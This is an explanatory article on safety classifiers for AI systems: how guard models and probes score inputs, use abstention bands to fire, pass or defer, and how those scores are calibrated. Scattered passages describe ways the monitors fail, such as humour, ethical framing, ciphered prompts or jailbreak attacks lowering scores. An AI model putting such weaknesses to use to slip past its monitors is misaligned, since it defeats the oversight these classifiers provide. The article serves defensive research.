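# Fire, abstain or pass: how safety classifiers use calibrated abstention bands, and what the bands do to errors

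## What are fire, abstain and pass decisions?

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how likely the text going into or coming out of an AI system is to be harmful. For example, developers may put one in front of a chat model so that a request for help with an attack triggers a safeguard before the model replies. Many classifiers either *fire*, treating the input as harmful and triggering the safeguard, or let the input *pass* as benign. A classifier with an *abstention band* can also *abstain*. When the estimated probability of harm falls in a middle range, it neither fires nor passes the input, but sends it to a *second stage*, which may be a human reviewer, another model or a default rule.

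Suppose someone asks a chat model how to find out which machines on an office network run outdated software with known security holes. A student on a networking course might ask this, and so might an intruder looking for a way in, perhaps in the same words. If the classifier fires, the safeguard blocks the request, and a student gets no help with coursework. If it passes the request, the chat model answers, and an intruder gets the same answer a student would. If it abstains, the second stage can look at the rest of the conversation, or ask whose network it is, before deciding.

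### Where the score comes from

The *score* is the raw number that a classifier gives an input. Many classifiers are *guard models*, language models that developers train or prompt to judge whether a prompt or response is harmful. A guard model answers in words, so developers have to extract a number from the computation behind the words. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) by computing a value called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converting the logits into probabilities. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe an open-source platform whose guard model gives its verdict in its first token, "safe" or "unsafe". They apply the softmax function to the logits of those two tokens. With *a* for the logit of "unsafe" and *b* for the logit of "safe", the score is:

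$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{b} + e^{a}}$$

If the question about the office network produces a logit of 1.2 for "safe" and 0.8 for "unsafe", the score is 2.23 / (3.32 + 2.23), or about 0.40. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. The formula ignores every other token. A model that puts 60% of its probability on "safe" and 40% on "unsafe" produces a score of 0.40. A model that puts 6% and 4% on them and the remaining 90% on unrelated words produces the same score, but its verdict deserves much less trust.

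Other guard models use variants of this calculation. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses a template that calls for "Yes" or "No" as the first token. Because the model may spread its probability over several spellings of each, the developers add the probabilities of all the "Yes" variants among the most likely tokens, do the same for "No", and use the two sums in the calculation. *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the first token of Llama Guard, another guard model, because Llama Guard outputs only a label and the evaluation required a measure that did not depend on one fixed threshold.

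A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. It outputs a score rather than a verdict in words. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the researchers take one vector per token from a layer near the middle of the model and run the probe on the resulting matrix. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can apply a misuse mitigation instead of continuing to generate text. The probe adds little computation because the monitored model computes these vectors anyway. The researchers report better performance than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

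Developers can also prompt a general language model to act as the guard. In *SelfGrader* (2026), the guard can be the protected model itself if the defender can read its token-level logits. The method turns the logits of a chosen set of tokens into a score and blocks the query if the score exceeds a single threshold.

These procedures do not make the score behave like a probability. A score of 0.40 is a *calibrated probability* of harm only if about 40% of the inputs that receive it are harmful, and a softmax output lies between 0 and 1 whether or not it is calibrated. Surface features of the text can distort the score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that humour in a prompt sometimes lowered the probe's score on high-stakes content, and that ethical-sounding language, such as a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering", could make the probe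 fail. To turn scores into calibrated probabilities, developers fit a map on a *calibration set*, which consists of labelled examples kept apart from the training and test data. They can also use such a set to choose thresholds. The rest of the example assumes that the 0.40 is calibrated.

### One threshold and two

With one threshold, the classifier fires when the probability is at or above it and passes the input otherwise. Wang and Li's platform works this way and offers presets at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The question about the office network fires at the 0.3 preset and passes at the other two. (The names of the presets invite a mistake. Wang and Li write that higher sensitivity means acting on weaker signals of harm, yet their "high" preset is 0.7, which fires least often. The numbers are the safer guide.)

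An abstention band has two thresholds, a *lower edge* and an *upper edge*. With illustrative edges at 0.2 and 0.7, the same request now falls inside the band:

```
One threshold at 0.5

0                       0.5                       1
|--------- pass ---------|--------- fire ---------|
                    ^ request at 0.40

Edges at 0.2 and 0.7

0        0.2                      0.7             1
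|- pass --|------- abstain --------|---- fire ----|
                    ^ request at 0.40
```

Written as a rule, with *p* for the calibrated probability of harm, *l* for the lower edge and *u* for the upper edge:

$$\text{decision}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } p \le l \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } l < p < u \\ \text{fire} & \text{if } p \ge u \end{cases}$$

The band does not have to be centered on 0.5. The right edges depend on how serious each kind of error is and how expensive the second stage is to run. Some systems instead fix the percentage of inputs they abstain on, so the edges shift as the traffic changes. The high-stakes probes, for instance, forward a chosen percentage of inputs, the ones with the most uncertain probe scores, to a more expensive language-model classifier.

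An abstention band handles errors from *ambiguity* better than errors from *novelty*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may abstain, distinguishes the two. Ambiguity arises when the model cannot recover the true relation between an input's features and its class, in some cases because the features do not determine the class at all. The network question is an example, because the sentence is the same whoever sends it, and more training data would not help. Novelty arises when an input is very unlike anything in the training data, for instance because an attacker has constructed it to mislead the classifier. An ambiguous input tends to get a middling probability, which puts it in the band. A novel input may get any probability, including one close to 0, in which case the classifier passes it with no sign that anything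 is unusual. Catching it may take a separate check on how far the input is from the training data.

### Errors, coverage and risk

Two true classes and three outcomes give six cells.

| True class | Pass | Abstain | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | False negative | Abstained harmful input | Correct fire |
| Benign | Correct pass | Abstained benign input | False positive |

A *false positive* is a benign input on which the classifier fires, such as the student's question when the safeguard blocks it. A *false negative* is a harmful input that the classifier passes. When the classifier abstains on a harmful input, the second stage may stop it or let it through, so these inputs need a separate count. Counting them as false negatives would make the band look useless, and counting them as correct fires would assume that the second stage stops all of them.

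*Prevalence* is the share of harmful inputs in the traffic, or the upper row's total divided by the whole table's total. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the classifier fires or passes. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those inputs, which is the sum of false positives and false negatives divided by the total of the Pass and Fire columns.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) used a separate model to predict whether each decision of a guard model was correct, and kept only the decisions with the highest predicted correctness. With Qwen3Guard as the guard, it could keep about 36% of the decisions (the coverage) at a selective risk of 10%. The other decisions, nearly two thirds of the total, need some other treatment. At 100% coverage, the selective risk is the guard's ordinary error rate.

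Selective risk counts false positives and false negatives equally, which can mislead when harmful inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that passes everything has full coverage and a selective risk of 0.1%, but it misses every harmful input. The two error rates therefore need to be reported separately.

### Origins and names

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters corrupted by wear and electrical noise, and that could reject a character instead of naming it. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. He also used an alternative criterion, minimising the error rate at a fixed rejection rate. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out a general relation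 between the two rates. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the rule now named after Chow, under which a classifier abstains when the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − λ, where λ reflects the loss from a rejection. With two classes and λ below 0.5, the classifier abstains when the probability of either class is between λ and 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.3 gives a band from 0.3 to 0.7.

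In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) had already described statistical tests with a middle outcome. After each observation, these tests accept the hypothesis, reject it or call for another observation. Wald's tests continue with the new data, whereas Chow's machine stops and leaves the character to someone else. Second stages for safety classifiers do either: some collect more evidence about the input, and others pass the decision to a person.

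Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions treats deferring, the middle option, as a decision in its own right, alongside accepting or rejecting the claim that an object belongs to some set. Each option has one loss if the object belongs to the set and another if it does not, and minimising the expected loss yields two thresholds on the probability of membership. *CATWAY* (2026) applies this scheme to robots, using a language model's confidence as the probability. It points out that the operator can change the losses without refitting the confidence estimator, because the estimate describes the model and the losses describe the operator's priorities. Similarly, if a safety classifier has a calibrated probability, a team that becomes more worried about missed attacks can move the thresholds without changing the classifier.

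The three outcomes have no standard names, and the word "reject" is especially ambiguous. In Chow's work, it means abstain. In Yao's scheme, it means pass if the set is "harmful inputs". An engineer who says a filter rejected a prompt probably means that it fired.

The mechanisms behind the middle outcome differ as much as the names do:

- *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a guard for AI agents to emit one of three decision tokens, for Execute, Ask and Refuse. Operators can tune the boundary between Execute and Ask, but whenever Refuse is the most probable token the refusal stands.
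- *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) uses Refuse, Review and Allow. The guard refuses if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise it sends the prompt to review if its most probable class has a probability of 0.55 or less. With only two classes the review rule would never apply, because a prompt below 0.43 for "unsafe" would be above 0.57 for "safe". Review therefore catches prompts on which the classifier divides its probability among several classes, which is not quite the same thing as a band on the probability of harm.
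- *MAS-Guard* (2026) has four outcomes: Allow, Reflection (the agent receives feedback and can correct itself), Confirmation (a user must approve) and Block. Its safeguards return yes-or-no triggers, and a written policy maps each violation to an outcome. No probability band is involved.

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and users choose whether to treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Wang and Li object that a middle label raises the cost of human review, and they prefer one adjustable threshold. But their own results suggest that many inputs fall under the middle label. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful inputs caught. On the English prompts of the Aegis benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it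 scored higher in loose mode, with 82.8 against 68.9 in strict mode. The people who labelled the two benchmarks probably judged borderline content differently, as Wang and Li's complaint about inconsistent annotation suggests. "Harmful" in the table above therefore always means harmful under a particular policy.

### Abstention and refusal

In research on chat models, "abstention" has a different meaning, which is that the model abstains from answering its user. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines it as the refusal to answer a query, and includes both "I don't know" and refusals because of potential harm. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for when the model gives no definitive answer because it cannot reliably resolve the query.

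When a classifier abstains, it sends the request to a second stage, and the user may never notice. Either sense of abstention can apply without the other. If a classifier fires on the network question and the chat model then declines to help, the survey's definition counts the reply as an abstention, although the classifier made a definite decision. If the classifier abstains and a reviewer clears the request, the student gets a complete answer. Evidence about one kind of abstention also does not carry over to the other. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites large evaluations in which language models did poorly at declining to answer unanswerable questions, but a guard model's ability to send the right prompts to review has to be measured separately.

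## When is it better to abstain than to commit?

Sending abstained inputs to a human reviewer costs money, sending them to a second model adds delay, and blocking them all by default also blocks benign users. Whether abstaining is worth these drawbacks depends on how often the classifier would have been wrong about those inputs, and on how often the reviewer, second model or default rule is wrong about them.

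Suppose a classifier with one threshold handles 1,000 inputs and makes 100 errors. Its developers add an abstention band that covers 200 of the inputs, including 60 that the classifier had got wrong. The classifier now commits on 800 inputs and makes 40 errors, so selective risk falls from 10% to 5%. If the second stage errs on 10% of the abstained inputs, it adds 20 errors, and the whole system makes 60. If it errs on 30% of them, it adds 60 and the total returns to 100, although selective risk is still 5%.

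The errors also have to be concentrated inside the band. If the errors had been spread evenly, the 200 abstained inputs would have contained only 20 of them. Selective risk would have stayed at 10%, and a second stage with a 10% error rate would also have made 20 errors on those inputs, so the total would not have changed.

Write *e* for the classifier's error rate on the abstained inputs, *s* for the second stage's error rate on the same inputs, *L* for the cost of an error and *c* for the cost of sending one input to the second stage. Abstaining lowers the total cost when

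$$(e - s)\,L > c$$

With *e* at 0.30 and *s* at 0.10, an error has to cost more than five times as much as a review. (The formula gives both kinds of error the same cost. In practice a missed attack and a blocked student rarely cost the same, and the difference affects where the edges should go.)

A calibrated probability gives a good estimate of *e*. If the classifier passes inputs with a probability of 0.40, it will be wrong on about 40% of them. But the probability contains no information about *s*, which depends on why the input is borderline.

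### Why an input is borderline

Sometimes a prompt contains signs of both benign and harmful intent. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected such prompts for the AIMS dataset. They trained three small models on part of WildGuardMix, a public set of prompts with harm labels, and averaged the models' probabilities of harm on the remaining prompts. They kept those averaging between 0.35 and 0.65, which is in effect an abstention band. One of these prompts asks for a comedy sketch, supposedly for a study of humour, that seems to deal with refugees but "uses misdirection". The research framing suggests a benign purpose, but the misdirection suggests a harmful one, and the annotator labelled the prompt "uncertain harmful".

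In other cases the text is clear but the policy is not. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked at replies in which a chatbot changed the subject after a user made a hateful remark. Some human raters considered these replies unsafe because they did not object to the remark, while the expert label was "safe". Rereading the conversation would not help, because the policy had no rule that settled the point.

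Context can be missing too. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* gives the example of a sentence that tells someone to go back to a particular region and could be either abuse or travel advice.

The two annotators for that 2026 paper could not judge such sentences without knowing the setting, and after discussion they labelled them non-harmful. The equivalent for a classifier would be to pass such inputs by default. The question about the office network is a similar case.

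Finally, the input may be unlike the training data. Suppose developers train a guard model on ordinary English requests, and an attacker sends one in a homemade cipher. The guard still produces a probability, but nothing in its training supports the number.

The second stage needs something different in each case. A closer reading may be enough to classify the comedy sketch, and the rest of the conversation may clarify the network question. Whoever owns the policy needs to rule on the chatbot's change of subject, and the cipher needs a reader who can decode it. A reviewer who sees only the sentence the classifier saw may do no better.

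### Ambiguity and distance

Researchers call abstention on ambiguous inputs *ambiguity rejection*. Abstention on novel inputs, which lie far from the training data, is *distance rejection* or *novelty rejection*. Hendrickx and colleagues relate these to two standard types of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much data the model has, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In their coin example, someone who has seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses puts the chance of heads at 0.5, and so might someone who has never tossed the coin. More tosses could change the second person's guess but would hardly change the first person's estimate.

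Novelty rejection responds to uncertainty from a lack of data, and ambiguity rejection mostly to aleatoric uncertainty. When a model is too simple for its task, Hendrickx and colleagues count the resulting uncertainty as epistemic but link it to ambiguity rejection. For instance, a classifier that only counts alarming words may give middling scores to both "kill the process" and "kill the neighbour", and more data would not separate them.

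A band works on one number, the probability of harm. The probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" have to add up to 1, so the classifier cannot express that an input resembles neither class. The simplest kind of probe shows what happens to unfamiliar inputs. It computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \cdot x + b$$

where *x* is the vector of activations, and training sets *w* and *b*. Edges at 0.2 and 0.7 correspond to values of *z* of about −1.39 and 0.85. The band is therefore a narrow strip along the class boundary, and the probe commits on everything outside it. A strange prompt with activations far from the training data may easily produce a *z* of 6 or −6, which gives a probability of 0.998 or 0.002. It lands in the band only by luck.

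Other methods, such as conformal prediction, can tell the two situations apart. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels built to contain the true label with a probability the user chooses. *Classification with Reject Option* points out that with two classes, a set containing both labels is an ambiguity rejection and an empty set is a novelty rejection.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes abstaining based only on epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training data would reduce. The usual Bayesian rule also counts the noise in the case itself. Under the proposed rule, a predictor commits on a noisy case if its training data are enough to establish how noisy the case is, because more data would not improve the prediction. This makes sense if nobody has more information than the predictor. It would be a poor rule for the network question, because a reviewer who can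 read the whole conversation can reduce uncertainty that a classifier given one sentence cannot.

### How much people disagree about the labels

Both error rates in the condition for abstaining assume that each input has a right label. For borderline inputs, this is often doubtful.

Six university students relabelled the AIMS prompts without seeing the original labels, and 27.5% of the labels changed. Of all prompts, 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students could also abstain, for example when a prompt was nonsensical or too ambiguous. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because the students had abstained.

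Training a classifier on the new labels instead of the original ones still raised its average F1 from 80.0 to 81.1. But all the prompts came from the uncertain range, so the study cannot show how much greater human disagreement is inside a band than outside it.

The choice of reviewer also matters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a large and varied group rate 350 adversarial conversations with a chatbot, and kept the ratings of 104 people. The majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations, including 30% where the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A second stage that followed the majority would release these against the experts' judgement. Only 6% of the overall ratings were "unsure", but this somewhat understates the raters' doubt, because a single "yes" to any safety question made the overall rating "unsafe".

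To find out why raters disagreed, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels in the same data and compared it with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's reply. Others filled a gap in the policy in their own way, as with the change of subject. Groups also differed. For example, when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters labelled the reply unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Better instructions would help with the misunderstandings, and a clearer policy would help with the gaps. But if people have different values, a more careful reviewer will not resolve the disagreement.

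A detailed policy can remove some of the ambiguity. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote a long policy for each category of harm, with decision rules and worked examples. They gave the same policies to human annotators and to language models from three companies, and counted how often three readers failed to agree unanimously about the user's intent. The rates per 1,000 conversations were:

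| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The people did not always apply the policy as written. Some filed a conversation under one category when several applied, and some reacted to alarming words without working through the rules. On a separate set of real ChatGPT conversations, models that read only a one-paragraph definition disagreed on up to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the full policy, the frontier models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The policy includes rulings on security questions with both legitimate and malicious uses, and a similar ruling might take the network question out of the band. Agreement does not prove that the labels are right, since three models can make the same mistake.

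### Does abstaining only move the problem?

Selective risk alone can't show that abstention helps, because it leaves out the second stage. In the example with 1,000 inputs, selective risk was 5% whether the whole system made 60 errors or 100. A classifier with a band may therefore look better only because someone else has to deal with the hard cases.

The objection is strongest when the disagreement is about values. Sending the cough conversation to a different reviewer changes who decides, but there may be no agreed standard by which the new decision is more accurate. A fixed default would take less work and be at least as consistent.

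The case for committing is much weaker when the second stage has information that the classifier lacks. A reviewer who can see that the user has spent an hour on networking coursework can judge a question about outdated software better than the classifier can. That advantage disappears if the review queue shows only the question.

Abstained inputs can also help a team improve its policy. Berlin and Swanda trace each disagreement between models to a section of the policy, have a model draft a correction, and ask a person to approve it. A team could do the same with the inputs in its abstention band, and each approved correction would settle similar inputs in future. This would not work for inputs that lack context, because the second stage has to look up that context for every new user.

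### Choosing which inputs to abstain on

A band on the classifier's own probability takes the fewest resources of the options because it needs no additional model, and operators can move its edges at any time. But it can only catch errors when the classifier is uncertain.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, studied a similar band for image classifiers under attack. Their classifier abstains on any image within a distance γ of the boundary between classes. To cause an error, an attacker has to push an image across the boundary and then a further γ beyond it. Let *F*(*m*) be the share of images whose distance from the boundary is less than *m*, counting distances as negative for images that the classifier gets wrong. If the attacker can move an image by at most ε, then

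$$\text{natural error} = F(\gamma), \qquad \text{adversarial error} \le F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$$

A wider band lowers the limit on successful attacks but leaves more ordinary images unlabeled, and natural error here includes those abstentions. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network to learn the classes and the abstention region together. It had lower natural and adversarial error than the band, and it usually abstained on images of pure noise. They suggest it did better partly because it could abstain on inputs far from the training data as well as on those near the boundary.

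Another option is a separate model that predicts whether the classifier's verdict is correct. This correctness model sees the input and the verdict but not the classifier's internals. *CorrectGuard* tests this approach with three classifiers (Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B) and 13 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and benign text. Each test held out one dataset and trained the correctness model on the others, so the test data came from an unfamiliar source.

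At a selective risk of at most 10%, the best correctness models kept between 23.8% and 36.1% of the decisions, depending on the guard. At 15%, they kept between 37.5% and 52.0%. The researchers also computed the area under the risk-coverage curve by sorting decisions from most to least likely to be correct and averaging the selective risk over every level of coverage. Without any ranking, this area equals the guard's ordinary error rate, which ranged from 0.330 to 0.438. The best rankings reduced it to between 0.170 and 0.217, so errors were concentrated among the decisions with low scores.

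These coverage figures are somewhat optimistic because the study used the test labels to find the 10% and 15% risk points. A team without labels for its own traffic would not know where to set the threshold, and the correctness probabilities were too poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data to guide it. Coverage also depends on access to the text. When a correctness model saw only a noisy, privacy-preserving fingerprint of each input, it kept 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions at 10% risk and less than 2% of the other guards' decisions. The study treats the guards as black boxes, so it does not show whether a separate correctness model works better than an abstention band on the guard's own probability.

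A second stage that uses a stronger model can correct many of a guard's errors, even without further context. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4, a much larger model, to say whether each verdict was correct. With only two classes, calling a verdict wrong amounts to choosing the other label, so the accuracy of these judgements is also the accuracy of a system that reverses every verdict GPT-5.4 rejects. Averaged across the datasets, such a system would raise accuracy from 58% to 84% with Granite Guardian, from 68% to 79% with Qwen3Guard, and from 69% to 83% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard. These figures cover all inputs, though, and the gain on a guard's most uncertain decisions could be larger or smaller.

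Developers can also train the classifier with a third class for insufficient evidence, such as *SAFETY SENTRY*'s Ask token. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). The data came mainly from public collections of sentence pairs, in which one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" does not establish that the manager approved all the new projects, so the right answer is TBD.

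On 44,597 test examples, the model's F1 averaged 82.5 over the three classes, with 79.6 for TBD. When Chandrasekaran forced the same model to choose between YES and NO, the average fell to 49.5. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of abstaining, because a model that can never answer TBD scores zero on that class, so its average can't exceed 66.7. Rejecting the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence raised the average to 86.3 on the rest, but that figure excludes the rejected cases, so it isn't comparable with 82.5. It does suggest that a confidence threshold is still useful when the model has already been trained to answer TBD.

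The model also gave a definite answer in about 20% of the cases where the right answer was TBD. When it wrongly answered YES in these cases, its average confidence was 0.74, so training a model to answer TBD does not eliminate confident errors. None of the data concerned safety. To train a safety classifier in the same way, developers would need examples labelled as having insufficient evidence, which a dataset with only two labels lacks. Even the AIMS researchers, who let their annotators choose "uncertain safe" or "uncertain harmful", merged those labels into "safe" and "harmful" before training.

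## How does a score become a calibrated probability?

Edges at 0.2 and 0.7 mean little until developers know how often the inputs with each score turn out to be harmful. Formally, a classifier is calibrated if, for every probability of harm *p* that it outputs,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

where *p̂* is the classifier's output. The condition applies to groups of inputs, and a classifier can meet it without being any use. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that gives every input 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but with edges at 0.2 and 0.7 it would abstain on everything.

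Much of the research uses a slightly different definition. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration in terms of *confidence*, the probability of whichever class the model predicts. Of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. With two classes, inputs with a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of harm both have a confidence of 0.8, so errors on the two sides can cancel out. Suppose 70 of 100 inputs scored 0.8 are harmful, as are 10 of another 100 scored 0.2. The classifier gets 70 + 90 = 160 of the 200 right, or 80%, so its confidence is calibrated, but its probabilities of harm are 10 points too high on both sides. An abstention band has one edge on each side, so it needs the definition in terms of harm.

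### Measuring calibration

To draw a *reliability diagram*, developers sort labelled inputs into bins by predicted probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the share of harmful inputs in each bin against the bin's average probability. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and a point below it means the classifier overstates the probability of harm in that bin. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many inputs each bin contains. A reader therefore can't tell whether a point far from the diagonal represents three inputs or three thousand.

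*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|h_m - \bar{p}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, *h*ₘ is the share of those that are harmful, and *p̄*ₘ is their average probability. The confidence-based version replaces *h*ₘ with accuracy and *p̄*ₘ with average confidence.

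This weighting can hide large errors in the band. Suppose 98% of inputs have probabilities near 0 or 1 that are off by half a percentage point, and the other 2% fall in the band and are off by 25 points. The ECE is 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.25, or about 1%, which looks excellent. ECE also doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low, and it changes with the number of bins. *Maximum calibration error* reports the error in the worst bin instead, but that bin may hold only a handful of inputs. For setting a band, the errors in the bins around its two edges are more useful.

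The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with *y* = 1 for harmful and *y* = 0 for benign:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which a forecaster can optimise only by reporting the true probabilities. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that such a score breaks down into several components, including calibration error. A single Brier score therefore mixes calibration with the ability to separate harmful inputs from benign ones.

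On a test set where half the inputs are harmful, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A second classifier outputs 0.99 for half of the inputs and 0.01 for the other half, and is right 90% of the time in each half. Its ECE is higher, at 9%, but its Brier score is better, at 0.098. If developers replace 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.01 with 0.10, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.090. Calibration error therefore accounted for 0.008 of the second classifier's Brier score, and the rest came from harmful and harmless inputs that received the same output.

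### Fitting a map to labelled examples

The simplest map to fit on a calibration set is *temperature scaling*, which leaves the classifier itself unchanged. With *z* for the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, and σ for the function that turns such a gap into a number between 0 and 1, the new probability is

$$q = \sigma(z/T), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The temperature *T* is the only parameter. Developers choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A *T* above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. For example, a gap of 4 gives a raw score of 0.98, and a *T* of 4 lowers it to 0.73.

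Modern networks usually need a *T* above 1. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, so its confidence rises above its accuracy on new data. Their tests covered image and document classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible map, with thousands of parameters, overfitted the calibration set and raised ECE to 25.5%.

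Temperature scaling can't correct a classifier's bias towards one class. A gap of zero between the two logits gives 0.5 at every temperature, so changing *T* can't move an input from below 0.5 to above it. If a guard model gives 0.3 to a group of inputs that are mostly harmful, temperature scaling can raise the score to 0.45 but not to 0.6.

*Platt scaling* adds an intercept to correct for this, and has two parameters:

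$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling when *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*. The intercept *b* shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. Its fitted value depends on how common harmful prompts are in the calibration set, so the probabilities will be miscalibrated if real traffic has a different prevalence. Platt scaling also fails when the relation between score and probability of harm is not S-shaped. This could happen if many of the highest-scoring prompts were harmless ones from content moderators quoting abuse.

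*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function that minimises squared error, and the data determine where the steps are. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the number of steps can grow with the sample, so the method has no fixed number of parameters.

Consider a calibration set with six examples:

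| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | benign | benign | harmful | benign | harmful | harmful |
| Isotonic probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the table, the examples at 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the fit averages them. Inputs with those scores then get the same probability, and no band edge can separate them. The fit also gives a new input with a raw score of 0.95 a probability of exactly 1, based on just two examples. With more data the steps become finer and less extreme, but overfitting can persist. In most of Guo and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression did worse than a cruder method that fixes the bins in advance. On a two-class task, judging whether film reviews were positive, it did slightly better than temperature scaling, with an ECE of 1.7% against 1.8%.

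*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) responds to evidence that isotonic regression sometimes produces poorly calibrated probabilities. The method runs isotonic regression twice for each new input, adding the input to the calibration set first as benign and then as harmful. The two results form an interval. For the input at 0.95, adding it as benign makes the top three labels harmful, harmful and benign, which average to 0.67. Adding it as harmful gives 1, so the interval is 0.67 to 1, which reflects uncertainty that a single probability of 1 would leave out.

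If a single number is necessary, a common choice is

$$q = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the lower and upper ends of the interval. This gives 0.75 for the input at 0.95. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) covers ways to merge the two numbers, and introduces faster versions of the method.

The end of the interval that comes from the fit with the true label is calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which end that is. According to *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval narrows quickly as the calibration set grows and widens when the isotonic fit overfits. A wide interval that crosses an edge of the band suggests that the calibration set has too few examples with similar scores to place the input on either side.

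The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Roughly, the new input must come from the same source as the calibration examples, so that their order carries no information. An attacker who writes prompts to get low scores breaks this assumption. The interval also depends only on the score, so a prompt in a homemade cipher that gets a common score will have a narrow interval, however unfamiliar its text.

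### How well calibrated are guard models?

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. They regard an ECE above 10% as poor. On prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. Several guard models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

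Jailbreaks made calibration worse. The guards' ECE was between 34.9% and 69.3% on prompts from automated attack methods, and between 12.1% and 30.8% on the replies to those prompts. A guard can classify attacks well and still produce misleading probabilities. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 on the attack prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%, and that was the lowest of the guards. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the replies. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala, although each figure comes from only about 60 replies, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples.

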